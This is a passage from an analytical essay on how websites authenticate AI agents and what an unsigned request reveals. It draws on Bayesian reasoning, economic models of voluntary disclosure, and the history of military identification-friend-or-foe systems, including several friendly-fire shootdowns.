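Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that their scheme is incompatible with any control that depends on knowing who misbehaved. Suppose the shop discovers that a visitor endorsed by an anchor has been testing stolen cards. With Web Bot Auth, the shop could block the signer's address and look through its earlier visits. With an anonymous credential it can do neither, and it can't tell whether ten suspicious orders came from one operator or from ten. It can lower the limit for everyone the anchor endorses or stop accepting the anchor, but both measures also restrict honest operators.

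An individual agent also gains nothing by behaving well. A record of 400 orders would justify selling assistant.example a gift card, but the shop can't build that record because it can't connect the orders. Only the anchor has a reputation, so the site's protection depends on how carefully the anchor vets operators. If registration is cheap, one operator can register many times and multiply its limit. Two operators that want to visit different sites can also pool their allowances.

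The anonymity is also incomplete. IP addresses and software details can still identify a visitor. An anchor with three customers gives each of them little anonymity, and a dishonest site that acts as its own anchor could use a different key for each customer to recognise them. The IETF draft states that it has not yet had significant security analysis, and that the nullifier in the underlying protocol does not appear to include the moderator's identity, which could prevent an agent from using one endorsement at several sites.

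Anonymous credentials would only partly remove the fear of refusal. A shop could not admit one company's assistant and turn away a competitor's if both used the same anchor. It could still reject every anchor that endorses agents, and a shop that wants no outside agents presumably would.

### Decentralised, anonymous, accountable

Cloudflare describes the underlying difficulty as a trilemma, because it is hard for a system that controls access to be decentralised, anonymous and accountable all at once.

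- **Decentralised and anonymous.** This is the web's default. Anyone can visit without permission or a name, and a visitor whom a site blocks can return under a new identity.
- **Decentralised and accountable.** Visitors log in, often through an account with another company. Sites can hold them to their record, but the visitors have to register and a third party learns where they go.
- **Anonymous and accountable.** Somebody has to set rules for admission and enforce them against people whose names the sites never learn. Cloudflare knows of no widely deployed system that achieves this. Its closest precedent is the set of companies that issue HTTPS certificates, which browsers can stop trusting if they break the rules, but that system holds websites accountable and not their visitors.

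Anonymous Bot Authentication belongs to the third group, and the anchors supply the governance. An operator wants to register with a few anchors that nearly every site accepts, and the draft describes the worst outcome as sites repeatedly asking agents for endorsements from new anchors. But if there were only a handful, they would decide who can send an agent to most of the web. Cloudflare insists that decentralisation is mandatory and that no single gatekeeper should control participation, but it admits that nobody fully knows how to build such a system. Cloudflare also has a stake in the outcome, because the draft suggests that a large company hosting many sites could act as an anchor.

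Ordinary sites could share the role by vouching for visitors. Cloudflare's *Building an open Agentic Internet* describes Private Access Control Tokens, which the company announced with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. A shop that knows a customer from past purchases could issue a token, and the customer's agent could present it elsewhere without revealing who the customer is. This helps people with existing accounts and a purchase history more than it helps newcomers.

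The requirements for getting a credential could also change. A token that now shows someone solved a puzzle could later require a recent phone from an approved manufacturer, or an account with Apple or Google, and people without these would lose access. As a safeguard, Cloudflare proposes requiring that anyone, anywhere, be able to build their own device and browser, use any operating system and still reach the web. An anchor that accepts only registered companies would already exclude people running home-made agents, who have the most to gain from anonymity.

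## When the absence of a signal is evidence

A site might learn something from a missing signature, even though honest visitors have many reasons for not signing their requests. Meunier and Major reject this idea in section 6.11 of the Web Bot Auth draft. They write that a missing signal is "not evidence about the party that did not send it", and that a site can't tell from an unsigned request whether the sender is a program, a person or someone trying to escape detection. Sites may treat unsigned requests as they like, but the draft gives them no grounds for treating these requests worse than others.

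As a general principle, this is wrong. If a railway announces every delay, a passenger who hears no announcement can expect the train on time. If it announces one delay in twenty, the passenger learns almost nothing from silence. Meunier and Major's draft itself treats a key missing from a directory that loads as evidence. This case is like the first railway, because operators list the keys they still use. Section 6.11 could still be roughly right about unsigned requests, depending on how often honest and hostile visitors sign.

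### Comparing rates of silence

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence. It is easiest to use with odds. If 10% of requests are hostile, there is one hostile request for every nine honest ones, so the odds are 1 to 9. When a request turns out to be unsigned, the site should update the odds like this:

new odds = old odds × (share of hostile requests that are unsigned ÷ share of honest requests that are unsigned)

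Suppose 90% of hostile requests and 45% of honest ones are unsigned. The ratio is 2, so a missing signature doubles the odds that a request is hostile from 1:9 to 2:9, a probability of about 18%. If both groups omit signatures equally often, the ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. If honest senders omit them more often than hostile ones, a missing signature is mild evidence that the request is honest.

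The economist Paul Milgrom defined these cases in general terms in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). An observation is neutral news if it is equally likely whatever the truth is, good news if it becomes more likely as the truth gets better, and bad news if it becomes less likely. Section 6.11 amounts to the claim that silence is neutral news. Under Milgrom's definitions, the starting belief doesn't affect whether news is good or bad. Two shops whose visitors have the same signing habits should therefore agree on whether silence counts against a visitor, even if one shop has far more thieves. They will disagree only about how likely a silent visitor is to be a thief.

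The formula doesn't include motives. A thief who has never heard of Web Bot Auth counts the same as one who deliberately avoids it. A missing signal can therefore be evidence that a sender is hostile even if the sender isn't trying to hide anything.

### A worked example with 1,000 requests

Suppose a shop receives 1,000 requests. People send 500 and never sign them. Honest agents send 400 and hostile agents send 100. Before the shop checks for signatures, 10% of all requests and 20% of agent requests are hostile.

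Early in the adoption of signatures, perhaps 5% of honest agents sign and no hostile ones do. The shop then receives 20 signed requests and 980 unsigned ones. All 100 hostile requests are among the 980, so a missing signature raises the shop's estimate of the chance that a request is hostile only from 10% to 10.2%.

Now suppose that 95% of honest agents and 5% of hostile agents sign their requests. The unsigned requests are then 500 from people, 20 from honest agents and 95 from hostile agents, so 15.4% of them are hostile (95 of 615). If the shop could somehow exclude the requests from people, the hostile share would rise to 82.6% (95 of 115).

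The last row of the table covers the case in which 60% of hostile agents sign as well.

| Honest agents that sign | Hostile agents that sign | Hostile share of all unsigned requests | Hostile share of unsigned requests from agents | Hostile share of signed requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | 10.2% | 20.8% | 0% |
| 95% | 5% | 15.4% | 82.6% | 1.3% |
| 95% | 60% | 7.1% | 66.7% | 13.6% |

Section 6.11 is nearly correct in the first row, which is probably closest to the web of late 2026, when some large operators had just begun to sign. Even a shop that could recognise every agent would raise its estimate for an unsigned one only from 20% to 20.8%. In the second row, the section is badly wrong about agents but only slightly wrong about requests in general.

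A site can learn only so much from a missing signature, because people's requests are unsigned too. Even if every honest agent signed and no hostile agent did, the unsigned requests would include the 100 hostile ones and 500 from people, so only one in six would be hostile. Better standards for agents can't raise that share, because people have no key to sign with.

In the third row, a missing signature still raises the hostile share among agents, from 20% to 66.7%, but lowers it among all requests, from 10% to 7.1%. This happens because hostile senders now sign 60% of their requests, while honest senders sign 42% (380 out of 900), since most honest requests come from people. A shop that ignored the difference between agents and all requests could mistakenly conclude that signatures are suspicious.

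Hostile agents can easily move from the second row to the third, because anyone can register a domain and publish a key. The more heavily sites penalise unsigned requests, the more reason these agents have to sign.

### Setting people aside

The figure of 82.6% holds only if the shop can tell people from agents perfectly. If it mistakes one person in ten for an agent, the group of apparent agents without a signature includes 50 people, 20 honest agents and 95 hostile ones, so the hostile share drops to 57.6%. An error rate that looks tolerable for detection in general makes a missing signature much weaker evidence of hostility, because people far outnumber unsigned agents.

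A shop can also mistake agents for people, and it doesn't look for signatures from people. This happens with a hostile program that imitates a person well enough, and with an honest agent that runs in the user's own browser, like Perplexity's Comet Assistant. The agents the shop does recognise may sign more or less often than the ones it misses.

Some parts of a website have no human visitors. For example, a shop might offer a separate address where programs can query its stock and prices without loading pages. All requests there are automated, so the shop can directly compare how often honest and hostile programs sign their requests. A missing signature could be strong evidence at that address but almost worthless on the shop's home page, which people also visit.

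The example counts requests, but one program could send most of the hostile ones. If a single scraper sends 90 of the 100 hostile requests and its programmer adds a signature, the share of hostile requests that are signed jumps to at least 90%. A shop with thousands of small visitors can therefore rely on last month's rates more safely than one with a few very busy programs.

### Silence from a known signer

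A missing signature is more informative when the request carries the name of an operator that normally signs. Suppose assistant.example signs 99% of its agents' requests, and the shop receives 1,000 requests from it in a week, 10 of them unsigned. In the same week, other senders make 40 requests with the assistant's name in the User-Agent header. None of these has a valid signature, because only assistant.example has the key. Of the 50 requests that carry the name without a valid signature, 40, or 80%, are false.

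Human visitors don't weaken this inference, because their browsers don't use the assistant's name. But the shop can conclude only that the request probably didn't come from assistant.example. The sender may be a thief, or a hobbyist who copied the header from a web forum.

The shop also needs to know that the operator signs nearly all its requests. While Meta was introducing signatures for Muse, an unsigned request under Muse's name could have been an ordinary visit from Muse. If an operator announced that it would sign every request from a certain date, sites would have firmer grounds for treating a missing signature as evidence that a request came from someone else.

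### The unravelling argument

The 1,000-request example treats signing rates as given, but operators decide whether to sign, and they may consider what sites will think of them if they don't. In an argument economists call unravelling, this pushes everyone with something good to show to reveal it, so observers come to assume the worst of anyone who stays silent.

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) uses boxes of apples to show how a missing label can be evidence. A box can hold up to 100 apples, and the buyer can't see inside. The seller knows the number and may print it on a label, print something vaguer such as "at least six", or print nothing, but any label must be true. A buyer who sees "at least six" should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have written "at least seven" and charged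 more. By the same reasoning, the buyer should conclude that a box with no label is empty.

Kevin Smith's Stanford lecture slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, use the example of students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. Suppose only students with at least 3.8 reveal their average. Others will then expect a silent student to have a 2.9, the middle of the remaining range, so every student above 2.9 does better by revealing their average. Once they have all done so, the expected average of a silent student falls to 2.45, so students above 2.45 reveal theirs too, and the process continues down to 2.0.

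Applied to the web, the argument would start with operators who know how often their agents cause trouble. Those with the best records would sign so that sites can recognise them, which would make the average unsigned agent look worse and give the next-best operators a reason to sign too. Eventually only the worst agents would be unsigned, and a site could safely treat a missing signature as proof of bad intent.

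Grossman asked whether laws that force sellers to disclose facts achieve anything beyond what laws against lying already do. In his model they don't, because even a monopolist with a poor product ends up disclosing everything. If the same were true of AI agents, nobody would need to make them identify themselves.

The model depends on several premises, some of which Grossman states openly:

- Disclosure costs next to nothing.
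- The receiver can verify what the sender discloses, so a sender with bad news can't claim to have good news.
- The receiver knows that the sender has the evidence.
- Better news brings better treatment.
- The receiver assumes the worst about anyone who withholds evidence.

All five are reasonable for apples. For agents, each of them fails at least some of the time.

### When disclosure is costly

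Suppose that labelling a box costs as much as ten apples are worth, and that every amount from 0 to 100 is equally likely. A seller with only a few apples will not pay for a label. Let T be the number of apples at which a seller is indifferent, and let c be the cost of a label. With a label, the seller earns T − c. Without one, the seller earns the average value of an unlabelled box, which is T/2 because unlabelled boxes hold between 0 and T apples. So

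T − c = T/2, and therefore T = 2c.

Sellers with fewer than 20 apples leave their boxes unlabelled, and these boxes hold ten apples on average. A missing label is still bad news, but it no longer means that the box is empty. If a label costs 50 apples or more, even the seller of a full box gains nothing by labelling it, so nobody uses labels and a missing one is neither good nor bad news. Kevin Smith credits this type of model to Jovanovic and Verrecchia, who published their versions in 1982 and 1983.

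For agents, the drawbacks of signing include having to build the system, losing privacy and risking refusal. In the apple model, every seller pays the same cost. Kevin Smith's slides mention a common criticism of this assumption, that the cost might depend on what the sender has to disclose. The drawbacks clearly vary for agents, since someone who runs an agent at home gives up far more privacy by signing than a search company does. Some of the most harmless visitors therefore have the strongest reasons not to sign.

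Companies also withhold information for reasons other than bad news. Kevin Smith cites research showing that companies often black out parts of the contracts they must file with the US financial regulator. The usual explanation is that competitors would benefit from the information. The regulator knows that the companies have it, so the gaps can't mean that they lack it.

### When good news brings worse treatment

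A seller of apples gains from proving that the box is full, but some good news harms the party that reveals it. In one group of models that Kevin Smith describes, a company with high sales keeps quiet because the news would attract new competitors. In another, by Wagenhofer, companies reveal only moderately good results, because very good ones would provoke a harmful response from someone else.

A shopping assistant can be in a similar position. It might be able to prove that it never uses stolen cards and that it finds customers the lowest price. Every shop would welcome the first fact, but the second is bad news for a shop that earns money from advertising and recommendations. The operator's silence then shows that it expects a poor reception, though not necessarily because its agents do harm.

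The simple theory also can't explain some disclosures of bad news. Kevin Smith cites a 2020 study by Bertomeu, Marinovic and Ma, who found that managers forecast poor results more often than models of voluntary disclosure predict. In his slides, Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for openness, or may fear lawsuits if they withhold bad news. Operators may have the same reasons for having their crawlers declare that they collect text for AI training, even when sites turn the crawlers away as a result.

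### When the evidence doesn't prove good intentions

A diamond seller can state the diamond's weight because anyone can weigh it afterwards. Grossman contrasts this with a doctor's claim to be the best ulcer doctor in the world, which nobody can check because "best" has no precise meaning. His argument covers only claims that can be checked afterwards.

A site most wants to know whether an agent will cause harm, and a signature doesn't establish that. A thief can sign requests as validly as an honest operator, whereas the owner of an empty apple box can't print "100 apples" on it. Honest agents therefore can't fully separate themselves from hostile ones by signing, so the first step of the unravelling never fully happens.

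The argument works reasonably well for operators with a long, clean record at a shop, because a signature lets the shop match them to that record. If a request is unsigned, the shop can infer that the sender probably isn't one of these operators. But the sender might be new, and a new operator has no record to show whether it is honest.

Grossman also considers goods whose quality is too costly to verify. A buyer can't easily check how well a car is built but can tell whether it has broken down, so a warranty takes the place of the label. A seller who offers less than full cover makes buyers suspicious, because a good car would cost little to guarantee.

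Operators of shopping agents could do something similar by promising to repay the shop for every fraudulent order. If two of an assistant's 400 orders are fraudulent and each costs the shop $180, the promise costs the operator $360, or 90 cents per order. A thief whose orders are all fraudulent would pay $180 per order. Refusing to offer this guarantee would therefore be better evidence against an operator than lacking a signature. But the shop has to be able to collect, so an operator it has never heard of might need to leave a deposit, which would again exclude some honest people.

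### When honest senders have nothing to show

In Milgrom's version of the argument, a salesman knows several facts about a product and may conceal any of them but can't misreport them. The model assumes that the buyer can tell when the salesman is hiding something, which amounts to verifying the statement "I have reported everything I know." Milgrom points out that this is a strong assumption and suggests dropping it, but doesn't pursue the idea.

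In *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, Dye (1985) examined why managers withhold information whose release would change their company's share price but not its future earnings. One answer, as Kevin Smith presents it, is that some managers have no information and can't prove it. Investors who hear nothing can't tell these managers from ones with bad news, so managers with bad news can stay silent without revealing that they have it. The same happens if some managers have the information but no credible way to convey it, or don't care about the share price.

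The apple boxes show how large the effect is. Suppose a share p of sellers can't count their apples and therefore never label a box. Their boxes hold 50 apples on average. The remaining sellers know their number and stay silent if it is below T. A seller with exactly T apples is indifferent, so T must equal the average content of all unlabelled boxes:

T = [50p + (1 − p)(T/100)(T/2)] ÷ [p + (1 − p)(T/100)]

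The top of the fraction adds up the apples in unlabelled boxes, and the bottom gives the share of boxes without a label. Solving for T gives these values, assuming that labels are free:

| Sellers who can't count | Average apples in an unlabelled box |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 10% | 24 |
| 50% | 41 |
| 90% | 49 |

Even if only 10% of sellers are honest but don't know how many apples they have, the expected content of an unlabelled box rises from nothing to 24 apples. Sellers who know they have fewer than 24 exploit this by leaving their boxes unlabelled. When 90% of sellers don't know how many they have, an unlabelled box is worth almost as much as an average one.

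An agent whose operator hasn't built a signing system is like a seller who can't count. It can't produce a signature or prove to the site that it is unable to. As more operators become able to sign, a missing signature gradually becomes stronger evidence against an agent. That change will be complete only if sites know that practically every honest agent has a working key.

Even agents with keys sometimes send unsigned requests. According to the *Request Signing* documentation for Everruns, a platform for running agents, if signing fails, for example because of a clock error, the software logs a warning and sends the request anyway, without a signature. This is sensible for the operator, since most sites don't require a signature, but the site isn't told that signing failed.

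A fault like this can quickly change what a missing signature means. Suppose one operator sends half of the 380 signed honest requests in the case where 95% of honest agents and 5% of hostile agents sign. If its signing system breaks down, 190 more honest requests arrive unsigned. There are now 305 unsigned agent requests instead of 115, and the hostile share falls from 82.6% to 31.1%. A shop that keeps using the old figure will misjudge many ordinary customers until the operator notices the problem.

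### How sceptical receivers are

Unravelling also requires receivers to pay attention to what senders disclose. Milgrom notes another possible outcome of his game, in which the buyer ignores every report and the salesman therefore reports nothing useful. He sets it aside as unnatural because a buyer has no reason to ignore precise information. This outcome is easy to imagine on the web. A site without software for checking signatures ignores them, and an operator whose agents mostly visit such sites has no reason to sign. Since few agents sign, the site has little reason to install the software. Neither side can then infer anything bad about the other from the missing signature or software.

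A receiver may also be able to take in only some evidence. Milgrom analyses a buyer who can absorb only a limited number of facts. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer concludes only that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Similarly, a site that checks signatures but can't read delegation credentials shouldn't hold a missing credential against anyone.

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested in the laboratory whether people draw the conclusions the theory predicts. In a simple game, a sender has private information and can choose whether to disclose it to a receiver, who has to act without seeing it if the sender keeps quiet.

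In one example of such a game, the number is equally likely to be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5. The receiver earns more for a guess closer to the true number, and the sender earns more for a higher guess. A receiver who drew no conclusion from silence would guess 3, the average of all five numbers. Senders with a 4 or 5 would then disclose their number, while those with a 1 or 2 would benefit from staying silent. A fully sceptical receiver responds to silence by guessing 1, so every sender with a higher number discloses it. A less sceptical receiver might guess 2.5. Senders with a 1 or 2 would still stay silent, and because their numbers average 1.5, the guess would be one point too high on average.

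The results resembled the in-between case. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, although the theory predicts that they would disclose everything. Jin and colleagues also asked senders what they expected receivers to do. These expectations were accurate on average and closely related to how much the senders withheld. Senders apparently kept quiet because they correctly expected some receivers to be too generous. Receivers' stated beliefs and actions both suggest that many were not sceptical enough about undisclosed information, at least without repeated feedback.

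This is strong evidence against assuming that silence will, on its own, come to mean the worst. Unravelling fell short even though every sender in the laboratory had private information, whereas not every agent has a signature. The experiment can't show how a shop's security team would behave, because the team may have years of experience and much more money at stake.

The finding about feedback may matter most for websites, because a shop gets feedback only about the visitors it admits. If it accepts an unsigned order from a thief, it finds out when the cardholder demands a refund, but if it refuses an honest agent, it usually learns nothing. So a shop that trusts unsigned visitors too much will tend to correct itself, while one that is too suspicious can stay that way indefinitely.

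To find out, the shop could accept a small random sample of the unsigned orders it would otherwise refuse, preferably cheap ones. Suppose it believes that 83% of these orders are hostile, but only 30 of the 200 it accepts turn out to be fraudulent. The true share is then nearer 15%, and the shop has probably overestimated how many honest agents sign or mistaken people for agents.

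## Identification friend or foe in military aviation

Air-defence crews identify friendly aircraft mainly through identification friend or foe (IFF), in which a radio query draws a coded reply. Crews can't experiment with unidentified aircraft the way a shop can accept a few unsigned orders to find out how many are fraudulent, because shooting down a friendly aircraft or letting a hostile one through can kill people. Air forces have used IFF since the Second World War and have investigated its failures in detail, so its history is good evidence of what a missing signal means.

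### Making the radar blip recognisable

Radar shows where an aircraft is but not whose it is. On 6 September 1939, three days after Britain entered the war, a false air-raid alarm sent British fighters up over south-east England. In what became known as the Battle of Barking Creek, Spitfire pilots mistook a group of Hurricanes for German aircraft and shot down two, killing one of the pilots.

To help radar crews recognise friendly aircraft, British researchers in 1938 fitted aircraft with antennas that strengthened the radar echo, but these worked only when the aircraft flew in certain directions. As a stopgap, the Royal Air Force (RAF) had pilots' radios send a tone for 14 seconds every minute. Several ground stations measured the tone's direction and worked out the aircraft's position. This needed many operators, and the results reached the radar crews by telephone.

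Mark I, the first IFF transponder, amplified the radar pulse and sent it back, which enlarged the aircraft's blip on the screen. A motorised switch turned the reply on and off so that the blip pulsed and operators would not mistake it for a large formation. The pilot had to adjust the amplification by hand during the flight. If it was too low, the radar station received no reply, and if it was too high, the set produced radio noise that disturbed other radars. Pilots often forgot the adjustment, and only about half of the replies were usable.

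Mark II adjusted itself and swept through several radar frequencies. Few aircraft carried it during the Battle of Britain in 1940, and German bombers exploited this by slipping into formations of British bombers returning from night raids. The RAF installed Mark II widely from the end of that year. But Britain kept introducing radars on new frequencies, and by 1942 there were almost a dozen variants of Mark II, none of which could respond to every radar.

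Mark III, which began to replace Mark II in 1942, had its own frequency band. Radar stations received a second transmitter, called an interrogator, that sent queries on this band, so one type of transponder could answer them all. The changeover caused confusion because aircraft with old sets couldn't answer the new queries. In September 1943 the British cruiser HMS Delhi reported that within a month it had encountered five versions of IFF and many friendly aircraft that showed no IFF signal.

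### Enemies who triggered or copied replies

Early transponders answered anyone who sent the right kind of pulse, so an enemy could trigger a reply and use it to find the aircraft.

The German transponder Erstling replied with a code that changed daily, which made its replies hard to copy, but it could not check who had sent the query. In 1944 British fighters began to carry Perfectos, a device that triggered Erstling and measured the direction and distance of the reply. German night-fighter losses rose sharply, and crews received orders to keep their transponders off until they approached their bases. Tired crews sometimes forgot to turn them back on, and German anti-aircraft gunners took the missing signal as a sign of an enemy and shot several of the aircraft down.

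The Allies also worried about copied replies. They had supplied the Soviet Union with 500 Mark III sets, and during the Korean War US commanders feared that hostile aircraft might approach a carrier while giving the correct reply. In May 1951 the US Far East Air Forces ordered its units not to assume that an aircraft was friendly because it gave a Mark III reply. Identification remained so poor that in August commanders decided to treat all aircraft as friendly, to avoid shooting down their own. This default was probably workable only because enemy aircraft seldom attacked ships in that war.

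### Coded replies and encrypted queries

Mark X, introduced in the early 1950s, used one frequency for queries and another for replies, so that one aircraft's reply would not trigger the transponders around it. Each query had two pulses, and the gap between them determined which kind of reply, or mode, the transponder gave. A gap of 3 millionths of a second signaled Mode 1, 5 signaled Mode 2 and 8 signaled Mode 3.

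An addition to Mark X allowed coded replies. A full reply has 12 positions, each with or without a pulse, which gives 2¹² = 4,096 possible codes. Military crews used Mode 1 to indicate the type of aircraft or mission, and Mode 2 to identify the individual aircraft. Civil air traffic control adopted Mode 3, so both airliners and warplanes use it.

Mark X still answered any query in the right format. North Vietnam used this to track American aircraft, and US pilots were soon flying over enemy territory with their IFF switched off. To solve this, the United States began to introduce Mark XII in the early 1970s. It added an encrypted mode, Mode 4, which works roughly like this:

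1. The interrogator and the transponder hold the same secret key, which changes regularly.
2. The interrogator uses the key to create an encrypted query.
3. The transponder checks the query with its own key and ignores it if the check fails.
4. If the check succeeds, the transponder waits for a short delay that depends on the query, and then replies.
5. The interrogator knows how long the delay should be and accepts only a reply that arrives at the right moment.

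The changing delay also makes it harder for an enemy who overhears the reply to work out the aircraft's distance. But both sides in Mode 4 hold the same secret, so an enemy who captures a working set can send valid queries as well as valid replies. The public-key signatures in Web Bot Auth avoid this weakness. Mode 4 also requires everyone to load the right key at the right time, and a friendly crew with yesterday's key gets no response, just like an enemy.

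An enemy can also drown out the replies by broadcasting on the same frequency. The United States began developing Mark XV, a system that would be harder to jam, but cancelled it in 1990 because equipping some 17,000 units had become too expensive. Mode 5, which most NATO countries began to adopt around 2016, uses newer encryption and can send more information, such as the aircraft's position. NATO has kept Mode 4 in service longer than planned because distributing keys and connecting older equipment have been difficult.

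### No reply means unknown

None of these improvements allows IFF to identify an enemy. A correct reply is good evidence that an aircraft is friendly, as long as nobody has captured a set or a key. An aircraft that gives no reply, or an incorrect one, is "unknown". It could be hostile, but it could also be a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder or a small civilian plane that carries none.

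As with unsigned requests, the meaning of silence depends on how common it is among honest parties. Suppose that 5% of the aircraft near a ship are hostile and that none of these can produce a valid reply. Bayes' rule then gives the following results:

| Friendly aircraft that appear silent | Chance that a silent aircraft is hostile |
|---|---|
| 1% | 84% |
| 5% | 51% |
| 50%, as with Mark I | 10% |
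| 100%, because the ship's own receiver has failed | 5% |

Even if 95% of friendly aircraft answer correctly, about half of the silent ones are friendly. If the ship's receiver fails, every aircraft appears silent, so the crew learns nothing from the lack of a reply. But a crew that doesn't know about the fault will still treat silence as strong evidence that an aircraft is hostile.

Armed forces combine IFF with other evidence, such as an aircraft's speed, course and altitude, its place of departure, flight schedules, radio contact and reports from other units. The Aviationist's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Allegedly Involved in F-15E Friendly Fire Incident* (2026) explains that a failed IFF check alone doesn't justify opening fire. Standard procedure in Western militaries requires visual identification if a crew can't identify an aircraft by other means.

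Self-defence is an important exception. US rules of engagement allow a commander to fire at an aircraft that attacks or shows that it is about to attack, without first establishing whose it is. A ship's crew may have less than a minute to stop a missile and no chance to see it first. The decision then depends on how the crew interprets the object's behaviour. (The law of war imposes its own duties in cases of doubt.)

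In four well-documented shootdowns, crews fired on friendly or civilian aircraft after the identification process had failed in different ways.

| Aircraft | What it sent | What the people who fired received | What they concluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iran Air Flight 655, 1988 | A Mode 3 code | The Mode 3 code, and a Mode 2 code they wrongly matched to it | An Iranian fighter |
| Two US Black Hawk helicopters, 1994 | The wrong Mode 1 code; Mode 4 uncertain | No valid Mode 1 reply, and a brief Mode 4 reply that disappeared | Iraqi helicopters |
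| RAF Tornado, 2003 | Probably nothing | No reply | A missile aimed at their radar |
| US Navy F/A-18, 2024 | Apparently normal replies | No reliable IFF information | An anti-ship missile |

### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when an Iran Air Airbus took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. According to Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*, the data tapes show that the airliner continuously sent Mode 3 code 6760 while it climbed steadily on a nearly constant heading.

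Crew aboard the Vincennes also reported a Mode 2 code that they associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War*, the signal came from a plane on the ground at Bandar Abbas, and an operator wrongly matched it to the airliner. The officer coordinating the ship's air defence also had the Mode 3 reply, but it didn't rule out a fighter because Iranian military aircraft were known to use both modes.

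The officer looked for other evidence by having a sailor check the published flight schedule, and the sailor reported that no flight was listed. The room was dark, Bandar Abbas and Dubai were in different time zones, and Flight 655 was late. The captain, Will Rogers, received a report that an F-14 had taken off. The ship then fired two missiles, killing all 290 people on the airliner.

The crew of a nearby US warship, the Sides, received the same Mode 3 signal. They correctly judged the aircraft non-hostile and turned their attention elsewhere seconds before the Vincennes fired.

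The first official account repeated some of the errors. Admiral William Crowe, the most senior US officer, announced that the plane had been diving at more than 500 miles per hour outside its normal air corridor. *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988) corrected him. The airliner had been climbing at 400 to 475 miles per hour and had stayed within the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Crew members had reported a descent during the encounter, although the ship's data showed a climb. Once they believed the aircraft was an attacking fighter, they apparently misread other evidence to fit that belief.

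### The Black Hawks over northern Iraq

On 14 April 1994, two American F-15s were patrolling a zone in northern Iraq where Iraqi aircraft were banned. The pilots expected theirs to be the first friendly aircraft there that day. They detected two helicopters and queried them.

The helicopters were US Army Black Hawks, and they were sending the wrong Mode 1 code. Aircraft were supposed to change codes when they crossed from Turkey into the zone, but nobody had told the Army crews. The lead fighter's equipment briefly showed a friendly reply in Mode 4. Further attempts got no reply, and the Air Force's investigators could not establish why.

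The F-15 pilots then followed the procedure for unknown aircraft and flew past to identify them by sight. The lead pilot mistook the Black Hawks for Hinds, a Soviet-built helicopter that Iraq used. Their external fuel tanks made them look more like Hinds, and the fighters passed at high speed. The second pilot reported seeing two helicopters, which the lead pilot took as confirmation that they were Hinds. The fighters shot down both, killing 26 people.

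Controllers aboard an American radar plane had tracked the Black Hawks as friendly earlier that morning but did not warn the F-15 pilots. *Operation Provide Comfort* (GAO, 1997), a report by the US Congress's audit office, later reviewed the Air Force's investigation. *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) summarises the causes as a chain of failures in command, communication, coordination and identification.

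This case shows why visual identification is not a complete answer to missing IFF replies. The pilots' visual check was not independent, because two failed queries and their expectations about who was in the area had already made an Iraqi helicopter seem likely.

### The Tornado and the Patriot battery

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile battery detected an RAF Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. The Patriot's software classifies objects partly by how they move, and it classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar transmitters. The Patriot crew therefore had reason to think that their battery was the target.

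The battery's crew queried the aircraft and received no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired in self-defence, killing both airmen. The British Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry concluded that the Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a failed power supply.

The IFF check could not correct the software's mistake, because an enemy missile would not have replied either. Information from other units might have helped, but the battery's communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, and the crew had only limited contact with their headquarters. The board also criticised how broadly the Patriot defined the behaviour of an anti-radiation missile.

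American air defences also mistakenly shot down a US Navy fighter during the same invasion, as Abraham notes.

### The USS Gettysburg

In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the US cruiser Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18 fighters returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The two-person crew of the first jet ejected just before the missile hit, and both survived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind another jet. The Gettysburg's crew also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

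The aircraft do not seem to have been at fault. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that IFF would have identified them properly, but the cruiser's system was not working. Several of the cruiser's watchstanders told Navy investigators that the display sometimes showed old replies or no Mode 5 replies, and that the system sometimes failed to match replies to the tracks on a network that combines several ships' radar data.

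According to The Washington Times (2025), the shift in the ship's combat information centre changed while the jets were returning that night, and the new operators didn't know about the malfunction. Investigators described the crew's trust in the equipment as "expectation and false belief" (Air Force Times, *Five minutes of chaos*, 2025).

Several other sources of information were also unreliable or missing:

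- Link 16, the network on which ships and aircraft share their positions, had failed for about three hours that evening and had been unreliable for weeks.
- The cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before firing.
- A radar plane overhead had trouble with its own radar.
- The Gettysburg had not taken part in planning the evening's air strikes, and had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier group.
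- The Navy had reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend against drones and missiles, which surprised the cruiser's captain.

The crew believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, and the system labelled the two jets "unknown". Houthi forces in Yemen had fired drones and anti-ship missiles at the group that night. An unknown object flying towards the ships looked like another missile, and the crew identified it as one.

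The label "unknown" was correct because the ship had no reliable identification of the jets. The mistake was to treat them as hostile when other evidence showed that they were friendly. TWZ reports that the investigation found the decision to fire "wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to the captain. The investigation also blamed crew members at several levels. *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that some had relied too heavily on the accuracy of the ship's technology.

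The mistake was also hard to stop. Someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", and reports of possible friendly fire spread, but the officer overseeing the battle watch took almost five minutes to order a cease-fire.

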